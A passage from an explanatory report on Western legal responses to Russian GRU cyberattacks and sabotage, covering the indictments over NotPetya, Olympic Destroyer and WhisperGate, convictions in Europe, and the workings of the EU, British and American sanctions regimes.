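Wire fraud is a less natural charge for sabotage, because it is an offence about getting money or property, and the hackers behind NotPetya wanted to wreck computers. Their ransom demand was fake, since paying it would not have recovered anyone's files. Prosecutors argued that the hackers had deceived their victims by logging in with stolen passwords and sending emails under false names. A defence lawyer could dispute whether that amounts to obtaining property, and might also claim immunity for an officer who was carrying out his state's orders. None of the 26 officers has appeared in court to raise either argument.

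### Why the indictments are so long

American procedural rules require only a "plain, concise, and definite written statement" of the essential facts. The 2020 indictment is 50 pages long, and the formal charges take up about seven of them. The rest is narrative, with details as small as the wording of fake emails. American lawyers call this a speaking indictment.

Defendants in Moscow will probably never stand trial, so the indictment may be prosecutors' only chance to set out their case in public. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the 2020 charges. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, he said that such cases served partly to reinforce norms of responsible behaviour by states. He also said the allegations showed that Russia's proposal two weeks earlier for a "reset" with the United States in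 cyberspace was "dishonest rhetoric".

Precise detail also makes a cover story harder to believe. In June 2016 a persona called Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian, claimed to have hacked the Democratic National Committee. According to the July 2018 indictment, on the afternoon before Guccifer's first post, GRU officers logged in to a Moscow server run by Unit 74455 and searched for English phrases such as "some hundred sheets" and "think twice about". Both phrases appeared in the post, published at 7:02 that evening Moscow time.

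Some details in the indictments have no obvious legal purpose. The 2020 indictment mentions that one officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, also sent deceptive emails for what looked like personal profit, and that his targets included Russian property companies and car dealers. This would presumably have interested his superiors, but it doesn't help to prove any of the counts.

Indictments contain allegations and very little of the underlying evidence. The 2020 indictment alleges that two of the officers celebrated after NotPetya, but doesn't explain how the FBI found out. Prosecutors also choose what to leave out. Fry and Rebo (2020) pointed out in *Summary*, a guide to the case for the legal website Lawfare, that the indictment names the leaked American tools used in NotPetya without mentioning where they came from.

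Charging suspects who cannot be arrested carries some risk, because a defendant who responds can demand to see the evidence. Concord Management, a Russian company charged in 2018 with interfering in the 2016 American election, hired lawyers in Washington and demanded it. The Justice Department dropped the case in 2020, partly to protect sensitive information. A GRU officer is less likely to try this, since he would have to appear in court in person.

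### The cases since 2018

| Announced | Unit | Who was charged | Alleged conduct | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 26165 and 74455 | 12 officers | Hacking the Democratic Party and election bodies; leaking documents | No known arrests |
| October 2018 | 26165, plus two officers whose unit prosecutors did not name | 7 officers, 3 of them already charged in July | Hacking anti-doping bodies, Westinghouse and the chemical weapons watchdog (OPCW) | No known arrests |
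| October 2020 | 74455 | 6 officers, 1 of them already charged in July 2018 | NotPetya, Olympic Destroyer, blackouts in Ukraine and other attacks | No known arrests |
| June and September 2024 | 29155 | 1 civilian, then 5 officers | WhisperGate; probing computers in NATO countries | All at large in September 2024 |
| December 2025 | None named; one of two activist groups allegedly funded by the GRU | Victoria Dubranova, a civilian | Attacks on infrastructure, including American water systems | Extradited to the United States in 2025 |

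The July 2018 case charged the most senior officers. Its 12 defendants included the commanders of both GRU units involved, Viktor Netyksho of Unit 26165 and Aleksandr Osadchuk of Unit 74455. Prosecutors said one department sent deceptive emails and another handled malware. The email department targeted more than 300 people connected with the Democrats, including the chairman of Clinton's campaign. He had over 50,000 emails stolen after someone followed the instructions in a fake Google security warning.

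Bitcoin payments helped investigators link parts of the operation. The officers used bitcoin to pay for servers and domains, and they had mined some of it themselves by contributing computing power to the bitcoin network. Money from the same mining operation paid for DCLeaks, the site that published stolen emails, and for domains used to steal passwords. The indictment separately charges Osadchuk and Kovalev with conspiring to hack election bodies. Kovalev and others allegedly stole the details of about 500,000 voters from one state's election board.

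The October 2018 case shows how the GRU combined remote hacking with travel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), officers in Russia first tried to steal passwords by email. To target Westinghouse, which supplies Ukraine with nuclear fuel, they registered a web address that matched a plausible one except for a "q" in place of a "g". When remote methods failed or didn't give them enough access, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov flew out to break into the Wi-Fi networks the targets were using. They did this in Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics and again in Lausanne.

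The group then published medical information about about 250 athletes under the name Fancy Bears' Hack Team, after altering some of the documents, and contacted about 186 reporters to promote it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* lists three conspiracy counts against all seven officers. Five also faced identity theft counts, and one of those five, Ivan Yermakov, faced individual counts of wire fraud. The two officers who had joined the trip to The Hague as support faced only the conspiracy counts.

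### The six officers charged in October 2020

The October 2020 indictment deals most directly with sabotage. Prosecutors accused six Unit 74455 officers of working together from November 2015 to October 2019 against Ukraine, Georgia, the French elections, the Winter Olympics and the investigators of the Salisbury poisoning.

Four of the six, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, each allegedly wrote parts of the NotPetya malware. Andrienko and Pliskin, a team leader, allegedly worked on Olympic Destroyer as well. The other two, Kovalev and Artem Ochichenko, are accused mainly of writing deceptive emails and researching targets. Prosecutors charged all six with every count, so a man accused of sending emails to Olympic timekeepers is also charged over the damage to a Pennsylvania hospital.

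Besides the two blackouts, the indictment covers a December 2016 attack on Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury. The hackers had emailed the treasury's system administrators an Excel file containing malware, and one of them opened the file and let the malware run. On 6 December, as the government was preparing its year-end pension payments, the hackers released a wiper called KillDisk, and about 150,000 electronic transactions failed. Frolov had designed the wiper to be able to draw a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot* on the victims' screens.

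NotPetya took more preparation. Many Ukrainian organisations sent tax information to the government using an accounting program called M.E.Doc, which regularly checked a server for updates. From April 2017 the hackers added their own code to the update files. The first altered file collected the official identification numbers of organisations that installed it, which let the hackers find out whose computers they had reached. On 27 June they diverted the update traffic to a server they controlled in France for a little over three hours. Computers that checked for an update during that time received NotPetya.

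So the hackers could tell one victim from another, but they still released a program that would spread beyond the organisations on their list, which makes it hard to treat the worldwide damage as an accident. Demers called that damage "entirely foreseeable".

The worm reached Heritage Valley at 7:23 a.m. through a connection to another infected organisation. Staff could no longer open patients' histories or laboratory results, and they had to repeat tests done before surgery. The statute requires a loss of at least $5,000. The hospital network spent more than $2 million on response and recovery, FedEx spent about $400 million after the attack on its subsidiary TNT Express, and a large American drug maker spent more than $500 million.

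The attack on the Winter Olympics began with emails. Ochichenko sent a fake CV in French to a company that was timing the events, and Kovalev wrote to athletes about changes to their accommodation. Their colleagues put malicious apps in a phone app store, where 47 accounts installed one of them. The more serious break-in was at an IT contractor for the Games, where the hackers collected passwords from over 16,000 of its computers and servers. They set off the wiper on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony. Pliskin had helped write code that made the computers harder to restart, and Andrienko had worked on disguising the program.

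Prosecutors presented all this as revenge for the ban on Russia's flag, announced on 5 December 2017, but they dated the first preparations to early November. The GRU may have expected the ban, since the doping scandal was two years old by then, but the motive is not quite as simple as prosecutors suggested.

The prosecutors were more careful about France. They alleged seven rounds of deceptive emails to more than 100 people, many of them in Emmanuel Macron's party, shortly before the 2017 election. One email came with a document Kovalev had made, supposedly a list of staff allowed to talk to journalists about the previous day's terrorist attack in Paris. The department spoke of "hack-and-leak efforts" in its press release, but in the indictment, which prosecutors might one day have to prove, they attributed the leak of the campaign's emails only to "unidentified individuals".

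The remaining acts were smaller. In April 2018, two days after a British defence laboratory announced it had identified the Salisbury nerve agent, Kovalev emailed about 60 of its addresses, posing as a German journalist. Ochichenko tested the defences of Georgia's parliament in the summer of 2019, a few months before the unit defaced about 15,000 Georgian websites.

### The WhisperGate charges

In the WhisperGate case, prosecutors charged a helper first and the officers later. In June 2024 they charged Amin Stigal, a 22-year-old Russian civilian, with one count of conspiracy. He faced up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged for Conspiring with Russian Military Intelligence*. That September a superseding indictment replaced the first, adding a charge of wire fraud conspiracy and five officers of Unit 29155. They were Colonel Yuriy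 Denisov, who commanded the unit's cyber operations, and four lieutenants.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged for Conspiring to Hack* lists victims with no military role, such as Ukraine's emergency service and food safety agency. The defendants used an American company's services to distribute wiper malware. They also stole data, such as patients' health records, and offered it for sale online. They had been probing computers in 26 NATO countries for weaknesses since August 2021.

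Demers's successor, Matthew Olsen, drew a wider conclusion from Stigal's role. In *Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks Announcing Charges*, he said that Russia gives cybercriminals a haven and that in exchange they are "on call" for its military and intelligence services. He added that Estonia had charged two of the same defendants. Parallel charges like Estonia's mean that a defendant who travels risks prosecution by more than one country.

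The officers in this case were charged more than two and a half years after the attack. Charges over NotPetya took more than three years. The officers caught in The Hague faced American charges within six months, but they had left their equipment behind. Without a find like that, investigators have to piece together each officer's role from company records and foreign evidence. American law usually gives them five years to bring charges, and for a conspiracy that period generally runs from the last act.

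### Who can be arrested

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so an officer who stays in Russia is safe from foreign courts. Western authorities came closest to arresting GRU hackers in 2018, when the Dutch found four in The Hague but sent them home. The United States charged all four that October, along with three others.

Helpers are easier to catch, since many aren't Russian or don't live in Russia. The best example is Dubranova, who is accused of working with two pro-Russian activist groups, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR) and NoName057(16). American officials say the GRU "founded, funded and directed" CARR, according to Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber*. The charges against her resemble those against the officers. In one indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs Dubranova* (2025), prosecutors allege a conspiracy to damage protected computers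 that began by November 2022.

Dubranova had been extradited earlier in 2025 on the CARR charges (Reuters, *Justice Department unveils new charges in alleged Russia-backed cyberattacks*, 2025). Ukraine's constitution bars the extradition of Ukrainian citizens, so she was presumably arrested in a third country. She pleaded not guilty in both cases (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal*). She faces up to 27 years in prison over CARR and five over NoName (SecurityWeek, *US Indicts Extradited Ukrainian on Charges of Aiding Russian Hacking Groups*). Cybersecurity Help's *Hacker linked to Russian-backed CARR and Noname(16) groups charged in the US* gave trial dates of 3 February and 7 April 2026. It is unclear whether either trial went ahead.

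Even an extradited defendant may not serve a full sentence. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman, when he arrived for a skiing holiday in 2021, and Switzerland extradited him to the United States. An American court later convicted him of trading on stolen company reports. One of his co-defendants was Yermakov, the GRU officer charged twice in 2018, who stayed in Russia. Klyushin was sentenced to nine years in prison but returned to Russia in the prisoner exchange of August 2024.

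Another arrest abroad may not be a GRU case, though it at first resembles one. Colombian police detained Denis Alimov in Bogotá on 24 February 2026 on an Interpol red notice, a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone. American prosecutors accuse him of offering $1.5 million for each of two dissidents, dead or kidnapped, and said they would seek his extradition. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Man Arrested for Plotting with Others to Murder or Kidnap Two Victims* (2026) does not mention the GRU, or name any service or country behind the plot. It does describe a meeting at a restaurant close to the headquarters of an "internal security and counterintelligence service", which in Russia would suggest the FSB.

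The case still shows what a red notice can do once a suspect travels. A notice may work less well against serving officers, because Interpol's rules bar it from political or military matters and Russia could object on those grounds.

American prosecutors can move much faster when a plot involves people on American soil. In September 2026 they charged five people over a Russian network. *US indicts members of Russian spy cell for plotting assassinations* (intelNews, 2026) reports that the network had tried that summer to recruit a Venezuelan in the New York area for a murder. It also allegedly offered an American in Vilnius money to burn down an electrical substation or a warehouse after he refused to kill someone. In the indictment, quoted by Lucas in *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in the U.S.* (2026), prosecutors call the network "one arm" of Russia's apparatus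 for attacks abroad. They do not attribute it to the GRU, and one defendant is thought to be an FSB officer. All five were at large when the charges came out, and investigators believed they were in Russia.

### Convictions in Europe

European prosecutors have had more success in court, because arson requires someone at the scene who can be arrested. Besides the Romanian and Czech sentences for the bus and factory plot, a Vilnius court sentenced a Ukrainian teenager in November 2025 to three years and four months for setting fire to an IKEA store. Lithuanian prosecutors had traced the attack to Russian military intelligence. As in the parcel case, though, the people who gave the orders were not on trial.

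Some European countries can try absent defendants, so they could in theory convict the officers as well, but such convictions may not stand. In 2019 a court in Montenegro convicted two alleged GRU officers in their absence of plotting a coup. An appeal court threw out the verdict in 2021, and a retrial in 2024 ended in acquittal.

Britain's first conviction under its National Security Act 2023 also came from an arson attack. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had organised the fire for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation with close ties to the GRU, after making contact on Telegram. He pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to preparatory conduct under the Act, and in October 2025 he was sentenced to 17 years in prison. Jake Reeves, who recruited others for the job, was sentenced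 to 12 years.

The Act also created an offence of sabotage on behalf of a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors need only show that the defendant ought reasonably to have known, given what else he knew, that a foreign power was behind the job. This matters for people hired online, whose obvious defence is that they thought they were working for an ordinary criminal.

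### Why Britain seldom charges GRU officers

The main British exception is the Salisbury poisoning. Police and prosecutors charged two GRU officers in 2018 and a third in 2021, all under the false names they had used to travel. The Crown Prosecution Service said it would not ask Russia to extradite them because the Russian constitution made a request pointless. Britain has relied on attribution and sanctions to respond to hacking, although its Computer Misuse Act covers attacks launched from abroad.

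British law partly explains this. Prosecutors must see a realistic prospect of conviction before they charge anyone. British attributions draw heavily on secret intelligence, and the law generally keeps intercepted communications out of court. So the NCSC can be highly confident that a unit was responsible while prosecutors have little evidence they could show a jury. English courts also rarely try someone who has never appeared before them.

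Britain would also gain less than the United States does from charging an officer. An English indictment is a short, formal document, and contempt of court rules restrict what officials can say about a defendant before trial. A British minister can much more easily name a GRU officer and describe what he did by putting him on a sanctions list.

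## Sanctioning officers, units and suppliers

The foreign secretary decides whether to put a GRU officer on a sanctions list in Britain, and the Treasury decides in the United States. In the EU, all 27 member governments have to agree. All three have listed GRU officers and units, and Britain and the EU have recently added a company that served as cover for Unit 29155's hackers.

### How the EU lists someone

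The EU created its cyber sanctions regime in May 2019 with two legal acts, because member states control their own borders but the EU can bind banks and companies directly. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* contains the travel ban, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* contains the rules on freezing assets.

Only a member state or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, can propose a name. Kaja Kallas, who holds that post, proposed the cyber listings of July 2026, and after the Leipzig drone incident Germany promised to propose names of its own. Whoever proposes names writes a short statement of reasons for each one and compiles a file of evidence.

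These files are confidential, but a listed person can take the Council to court and will normally get to see the evidence there. Governments therefore prefer material they can safely disclose, such as press reports, company registers and foreign indictments. Sometimes this evidence looks thin. In the annex to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), ministers accuse Anatolii Prizenko, a Moldovan businessman, of sending people to France to paint Stars of David in the streets, but they cite only "media reports" for the claim that this was done for the GRU. An American indictment or a set of Dutch slides is much better evidence and lets a European government make a case against an officer without using its own secrets.

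Diplomats from the 27 states review the draft, and their ministers must adopt it unanimously, so any one government can block a listing. The last stage can be quick. The draft of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2026), which lists the GRU general Ivan Kasyanenko, was ready on 7 July 2026, and ministers adopted it six days later.

The EU publishes each listing in its Official Journal, with the reasons and any identifying details, such as a date of birth or passport number. The July 2026 listings took effect the day they were published. Listed people learn of the decision only afterwards, since a warning would give them time to move their money. They can submit objections, which the Council must consider. The Council must also review the whole cyber list at least once a year.

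They can also sue in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed for allegedly financing terrorism. Since then judges have asked whether at least one of the stated reasons for a listing rests on a "sufficiently solid factual basis". This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, but the Council still loses some cases. A serving GRU officer has little reason to sue, because he would have to hire European lawyers to deny that he had carried out his official duties.

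A listing under the cyber regime does not formally blame Russia. The preamble to the 2019 decision distinguishes sanctions on an attacker from attribution to a state, which each member government remains free to make or not. Governments can therefore agree to sanction an attacker without agreeing to blame a state. Even so, it is hard to sanction a department of the Russian General Staff without implying that Russia was responsible.

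### What makes a cyberattack serious enough

The 2019 regulation covers accessing a computer system without permission, disrupting it, tampering with its data, and intercepting data in transit. Tampering includes theft of data, money or intellectual property, so the regime applies to espionage as well as sabotage. A failed attempt counts if it could have had a significant effect.

The attack must also be an external threat to the EU or its members. It is external if it meets any one of four conditions:

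- it comes from outside the EU
- it uses infrastructure outside the EU
- the attacker is based or operates outside the EU
- someone outside the EU supports, directs or controls it

So a hacker in Warsaw who takes orders from Moscow qualifies. An attack threatens a member state if it affects systems of the following kinds, though the list is not exhaustive:

- critical infrastructure, including undersea cables and satellites
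- essential services, in particular energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, plus any other sector essential to that state
- critical state functions, such as defence, elections, internal security and diplomacy
- the storage or processing of classified information
- government computer emergency response teams

Attacks on the EU's own institutions, missions and envoys also count. The Council can also respond to attacks on other countries or international organisations where this serves the EU's foreign policy, and it has done so after attacks on Ukraine.

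Finally, the effect must be significant. The regulation gives seven factors, any of which can count towards that:

1. how far-reaching or severe the disruption was, including to the economy, essential services, the state or public safety
2. how many people or organisations it affected
3. how many member states it concerned
4. how much money the victims lost, for example through large-scale theft of funds or intellectual property
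5. how much the attackers or others gained
6. how much data the attackers stole, or what kind
7. how commercially sensitive the data was

None of the seven criteria has a threshold, and the Council rarely explains in public how an attack met them. Nearly every entry in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) ends with the stock statement that the attacks had "a significant effect", but none quantifies the damage. The only specific incident in the entry for Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian hacking group, is an attack on a Danish water utility in December 2024.

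If an attack passes the test, the Council can list those responsible, anyone who gave financial, technical or material support, and anyone associated with either. The last two categories cover suppliers and front companies.

### The regime for Russia's destabilising acts

The cyber regime is no use against someone who posts a firebomb. In October 2024 the EU set up a separate regime for what it calls Russia's destabilising activities. Since an amendment in May 2025 it has covered eight kinds of conduct:

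- undermining elections, public order or the constitution
- organising violent demonstrations
- physical or other violence, including intimidation of Russia's critics
- manipulating information
- action against democratic institutions, the economy or public services, and damage to critical infrastructure, including by sabotage or hacking
- using migrants to put pressure on a state
- exploiting a war or instability, for instance to get at another country's natural resources
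- stirring up violent conflict outside the EU

Under this regime the Council does not have to show that an act had a significant effect, but the acts or policies must be "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The cyber regime does not require that attribution, so the Council can use it to list a Russian ransomware gang without deciding who protects the gang. To list the organiser of an arson attack under this regime, the Council must be prepared to connect him to the Russian government.

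Hacking can fall under either regime, and the Council has used both against Unit 29155. The newer one has offered more options since May 2025, when ministers gave themselves the power to ban all dealings with particular ships, aircraft, buildings, ports or network equipment used in destabilising activities. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) mentions servers as one possible target. Ministers can also cut off foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms that handle money for these activities.

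### The GRU on the EU's lists

The table shows the EU's GRU-related listings under these two regimes. The last column is the total number of names on the cyber list at that point, including Chinese and North Korean ones.

| Date | Regime | Names linked to the GRU | Main grounds | Cyber list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Cyber | Unit 74455's main centre; the four officers caught in The Hague | NotPetya and the blackouts in Ukraine; the attempt on the OPCW | 6 people, 3 entities |
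| October 2020 | Cyber | Unit 26165; Igor Kostyukov, head of the GRU; Dmitry Badin, an officer | Hacking the German parliament, the Bundestag, in 2015 | 8 people, 4 entities |
| December 2024 | Destabilising acts | Unit 29155 and its commander; three other officers | Sabotage and arson; operations in Africa | 14 people, 4 entities |
| January 2025 | Cyber | Three officers of Unit 29155 | Hacking Estonian ministries in 2020 | 17 people, 4 entities |
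| December 2025 | Destabilising acts | Members of Unit 29155 and of its hacking arm, Cadet Blizzard | Attacks on governments in Ukraine, the EU and NATO | Not affected |
| July 2026 | Cyber | Two officers of Unit 29155 and their company, Impuls; two hackers from the activist group CARR; Z-Pentest | WhisperGate; attacks on transport, water and other services | 27 people, 11 entities |
| July 2026 | Destabilising acts | Ivan Kasyanenko, deputy commander of the GRU's Special Operations Service | The Salisbury poisoning; operations in Afghanistan, Africa and Europe | Not affected |

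The EU has been slow to impose sanctions, listing Unit 74455 three years after NotPetya and Unit 26165 more than five years after the Bundestag hack. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the EU had no cyber sanctions regime before May 2019. But the Council also took until July 2026 to list Impuls for supporting the unit behind the January 2022 WhisperGate attack. The Council moves faster when someone else has already published a case. American prosecutors charged Colonel Yuriy Denisov of Unit 29155 in September 2024, and the Council listed him the following January.

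The first listings under the new regime, in December 2024, covered 16 people and three entities, according to The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over ‘Russian hybrid threats’*. The Council gave fairly specific reasons for listing three of the GRU officers. It accused Colonel Denis Smolyaninov of recruiting saboteurs in the EU through social media. Vladimir Lipchenko, who worked in his department, allegedly recruited someone to throw Molotov cocktails at the Museum of the Occupation in Riga. Yuriy Sizov allegedly targeted a hypermarket chain in Kyiv, and used a branch of the same chain near Moscow to film a video lesson on planting a bomb in a shop.

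The Council listed Andrey Averyanov, the commander of Unit 29155, for running Russia's military operations in Africa, where Russian forces protect juntas and took over a gold mine in Mali. It did not mention the explosions in Vrbětice or the Salisbury poisoning, although Britain ties his unit to both. The African case may have been easier to document, or easier for all 27 governments to accept. The published reasons for a listing are therefore a poor guide to everything a government believes an officer has done.

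They can also be wrong about which agency someone works for. In June 2024 the Council listed two members of the hacking group Callisto. EU Reporter's *Six people sanctioned for cyber attacks against EU member states and Ukraine* describes the group as made up of Russian military intelligence officers, but Britain and the United States had tied it to the FSB six months before the listing. The table leaves those two members out.

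The January 2025 listings brought the cyber regime to 17 people and four entities, EUbusiness reported. The regime for destabilising activities grew much faster, to 59 people and 17 entities by 15 December 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025). Many of those people are propagandists, so the size of that list is a poor measure of the response to GRU sabotage.

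### The joint package of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain used their cyber sanctions in parallel for the first time. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, and the Associated Press' *EU and Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying campaign* (2026) both put the EU's share at nine people and four entities. Those totals are correct for the whole day, but the cyber sanctions regulation adopted that day adds only eight people (entries 20 to 27) and four entities (entries 8 to 11). The EU put the ninth person, Kasyanenko, on the other list.

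Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* gives a total of 19 people and seven entities in May 2026, which matches the numbering. The July additions therefore brought the totals to 27 people and 11 entities. In November the Council added the activist group NoName057(16), which makes 12 entities unless ministers have removed one since.

Only three of the nine people are GRU officers. They are Kasyanenko and two officers of Unit 29155, Evgeniy Bashev and Roman Puntus. Two more, Yuliya Pankratova and Denis Degtyarenko, allegedly hacked for CARR, which the Council links to Unit 74455. The other four come from organised cybercrime. One is a senior figure behind the Trickbot and Conti malware, and another owns Media Land, a company that rents servers to criminals. The last two are behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords.

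The EU announced its sanctions on the same day that it and Britain blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's energy system. But the EU's sanctions targeted other people, and the Council did not identify anyone on the list as an FSB officer.

Bashev owns and runs Impuls, whose address in the EU's regulation is a flat in Rostov-on-Don. According to the Council of the EU, the company gave the unit's hackers cover, servers and a way to make payments. It also put the GRU in touch with outside hackers while having no formal connection to the Russian state. The UK government added that the unit had worked with Impuls to recruit hackers from Russian universities. The Council also says Puntus set up a front company called "Aegeon-Impulse", but does not say whether this is the same business.

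Britain listed 24 people and companies that day. According to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions*, it put 14 under its cyber regime and ten, all connected with the propaganda outlet Rybar, under its Russia regime. Only eight of the names are also on the EU's list, including Kasyanenko, Bashev, Puntus and Impuls. Britain went higher up the GRU, listing two senior leaders, Vyacheslav Stafeyev and Ivan Senin, whom the EU did not list.

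Some of the differences come from earlier listings. Britain did not need to list the Trickbot leader in July because it had done so in 2023. The United States had already listed at least six of the 12 names in the EU's record cyber package, including the two CARR hackers in July 2024 and Media Land in November 2025.

### How British law differs

Britain applied the EU's sanctions until the end of 2020 and now has its own. Its cyber regulations cover hacking that undermines, or is meant to undermine, the security, prosperity or integrity of Britain or any other country. They also cover hacking that causes economic loss, interferes with an international organisation or affects a significant number of people indiscriminately. The foreign secretary can sanction someone with only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that they were involved, and doesn't need another government's agreement. A listed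 person can ask ministers to reconsider and then challenge the decision in the High Court.

Since 2022 ministers have also had an urgent procedure for copying names from the lists of the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada. A copied listing lasts 56 days, and ministers can extend it once while they build their own case.

Britain can more easily list many officers at once because a minister can impose sanctions alone. The Moscow Times reported that Britain listed 18 GRU officers and the three units on 18 July 2025. The EU has never listed so many GRU officers in one day. But this power does not ensure quick action, since a minister can also choose to wait. The July 2025 sanctions also covered operations that were years old, such as the 2013 hacking of Yulia Skripal's email.

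### American law and the listings of 2018

The main American instrument is Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015. It rests on a 1977 law that lets the president block foreign property during a declared national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) chooses whom to sanction without needing a vote, in consultation with the attorney general and the secretary of state.

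Presidents have amended the order three times. In December 2016, after the Democratic Party hack, President Obama extended it to election interference and put the whole GRU on the list, along with four of its leaders. The EU's cyber list still names only GRU centres and units. In January 2025 President Biden loosened the test, so that hacking need only pose a "threat", rather than a "significant threat", to America's security, foreign policy or economy. That June President Trump limited the order to foreigners but otherwise kept it.

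The hacking must also have one of several specified aims or features, such as harming critical infrastructure, stealing trade secrets or extorting a ransom. Like the EU, the Treasury can sanction suppliers who gave material or technological support.

To make sure that presidents used these powers against Russia, Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) in 2017. The act requires the president to sanction anyone who knowingly carries out significant cyberattacks for the Russian government, and it gives Congress a chance to object before a president makes major cuts to the sanctions on Russia. The Treasury first used the act's cyber provision on 15 March 2018, when it listed the GRU, the FSB and six senior GRU officials, partly for the NotPetya attack less than nine months earlier. In December it added 15 more GRU officers, including the four from The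 Hague.

An American listing can do more damage than a European one because so much international business runs through dollars and American banks. Under CAATSA, the United States can also impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for the people it lists. This gives a bank in Dubai, for example, good reason to follow American sanctions even if it has no legal duty to follow British ones.

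In July 2026, Kostyukov's entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still carried such a warning, though it listed him as the GRU's first deputy chief, a post he left when he took over the agency in 2018.

### The United States since January 2025

The United States has continued to sanction Russian hackers and their suppliers since President Trump returned to office, but it appears to have stopped adding GRU officers. The last clear GRU case came three weeks before his return, on 31 December 2024, when the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* announced sanctions on a Moscow organisation affiliated with the GRU, and on its director, over attempts to interfere in that year's presidential election. The length of the sanctions list makes it hard to prove that no GRU officer has been added since, but the United States announced no equivalent measures on the day of the British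 action of 2025 or the joint package of 2026.

The listings since then have a different character:

- In February, July and November 2025 the Treasury listed Russian companies that rent servers to ransomware gangs. Britain and Australia joined in the first and last of these actions.
- In February 2026 it listed four people and three entities, some of them in Russia and the United Arab Emirates, as reported in Reuters' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). For at least one of the people, OFAC cited a law against the theft of American trade secrets as well as CAATSA.
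- In mid-2026 it listed a network service used by ransomware gangs, the man who ran it, and a Belarusian who sold tools for disguising malware. Britain sanctioned other cybercriminals the same day.
- In October 2026 it listed two Russians for laundering the wages of North Koreans working remotely for American companies, according to Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*.

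All of these people are accused of committing crimes for money, and most of the alleged victims are businesses. The US Treasury's announcement of the mid-2026 action, *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*, does not mention the Russian government. It cites a March 2026 order in which the president told agencies to protect Americans from cybercrime and fraud.

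One possible explanation is that the Treasury has less left to do. It blocked the whole GRU ten years ago, so an American who knowingly does business with the agency is already breaking the law. But earlier administrations still sanctioned individual officers, which made it easier for banks to recognise them.

Another possible explanation is that the White House did not want to provoke Moscow while trying to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. But during the same talks, in October 2025, the administration imposed much more painful sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. A change of priorities seems to fit the record better, since the Treasury has sanctioned people who steal from Americans and left Europeans to deal with the officers who attack Europe.

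Prosecutors have been more outspoken. In December 2025 the Justice Department publicly tied the GRU to CARR when it announced the charges against Victoria Dubranova. The administration also does not seem to have removed the GRU's leaders from the sanctions list, and it has cooperated with Britain on ransomware. But Britain and the EU have been imposing new sanctions on the GRU itself without American help.

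### What a listing changes

Being sanctioned changes very little in the daily life of a junior officer in Moscow, though a US listing may lead banks outside the West to refuse him too. If he was already under indictment, the risk of arrest abroad gave him a stronger reason to stay in Russia than a travel ban does.

A travel ban can work against an indictment, because police cannot arrest a suspect until he arrives, and a border guard enforcing the ban would turn him away. EU governments can lift the ban for judicial proceedings, and the 2024 regime specifically allows this for extradition. However, the authorities have to know that he is coming, and the public listing may already have warned him not to travel.

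Commanders have more to lose because they are more likely to own property abroad or have relatives with interests there. The EU can also freeze relatives' assets if it can show a connection. In 2024 it sanctioned the Russian businessman Visa Mizaev over an FSB operation against German intelligence, along with his wife, Olga Belyavtseva, who co-owned companies with him. The Council argued that he had raised money and hidden his assets by selling shares to her.

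A sanctioned senior official can still travel widely. Kostyukov has been under American sanctions since 2016 and European ones since 2020. He took part in Russia's talks with Ukraine in Istanbul in 2025, and in January 2026 he led the Russian delegation that met American and Ukrainian officials in Abu Dhabi. Neither Turkey nor the Emirates applies these sanctions, and nobody at either set of talks seems to have treated his listing as an obstacle.

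The effect on a company can be more immediate. Impuls was useful because it looked like an ordinary small business, but the EU's Official Journal now lists its name, address and registration number. A European hosting firm that rents it a server breaks the law. EU law protects suppliers who did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect whom they were dealing with, whereas American and British authorities can fine a firm even if it did not know. The GRU can register another company in far less time than the EU takes to list one.

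The Council lists ML.Cloud, the sister company of Media Land, as registered in Riga, so Latvian authorities can enforce the sanctions against it on their own territory. This is not possible with most companies that serve Russian intelligence.

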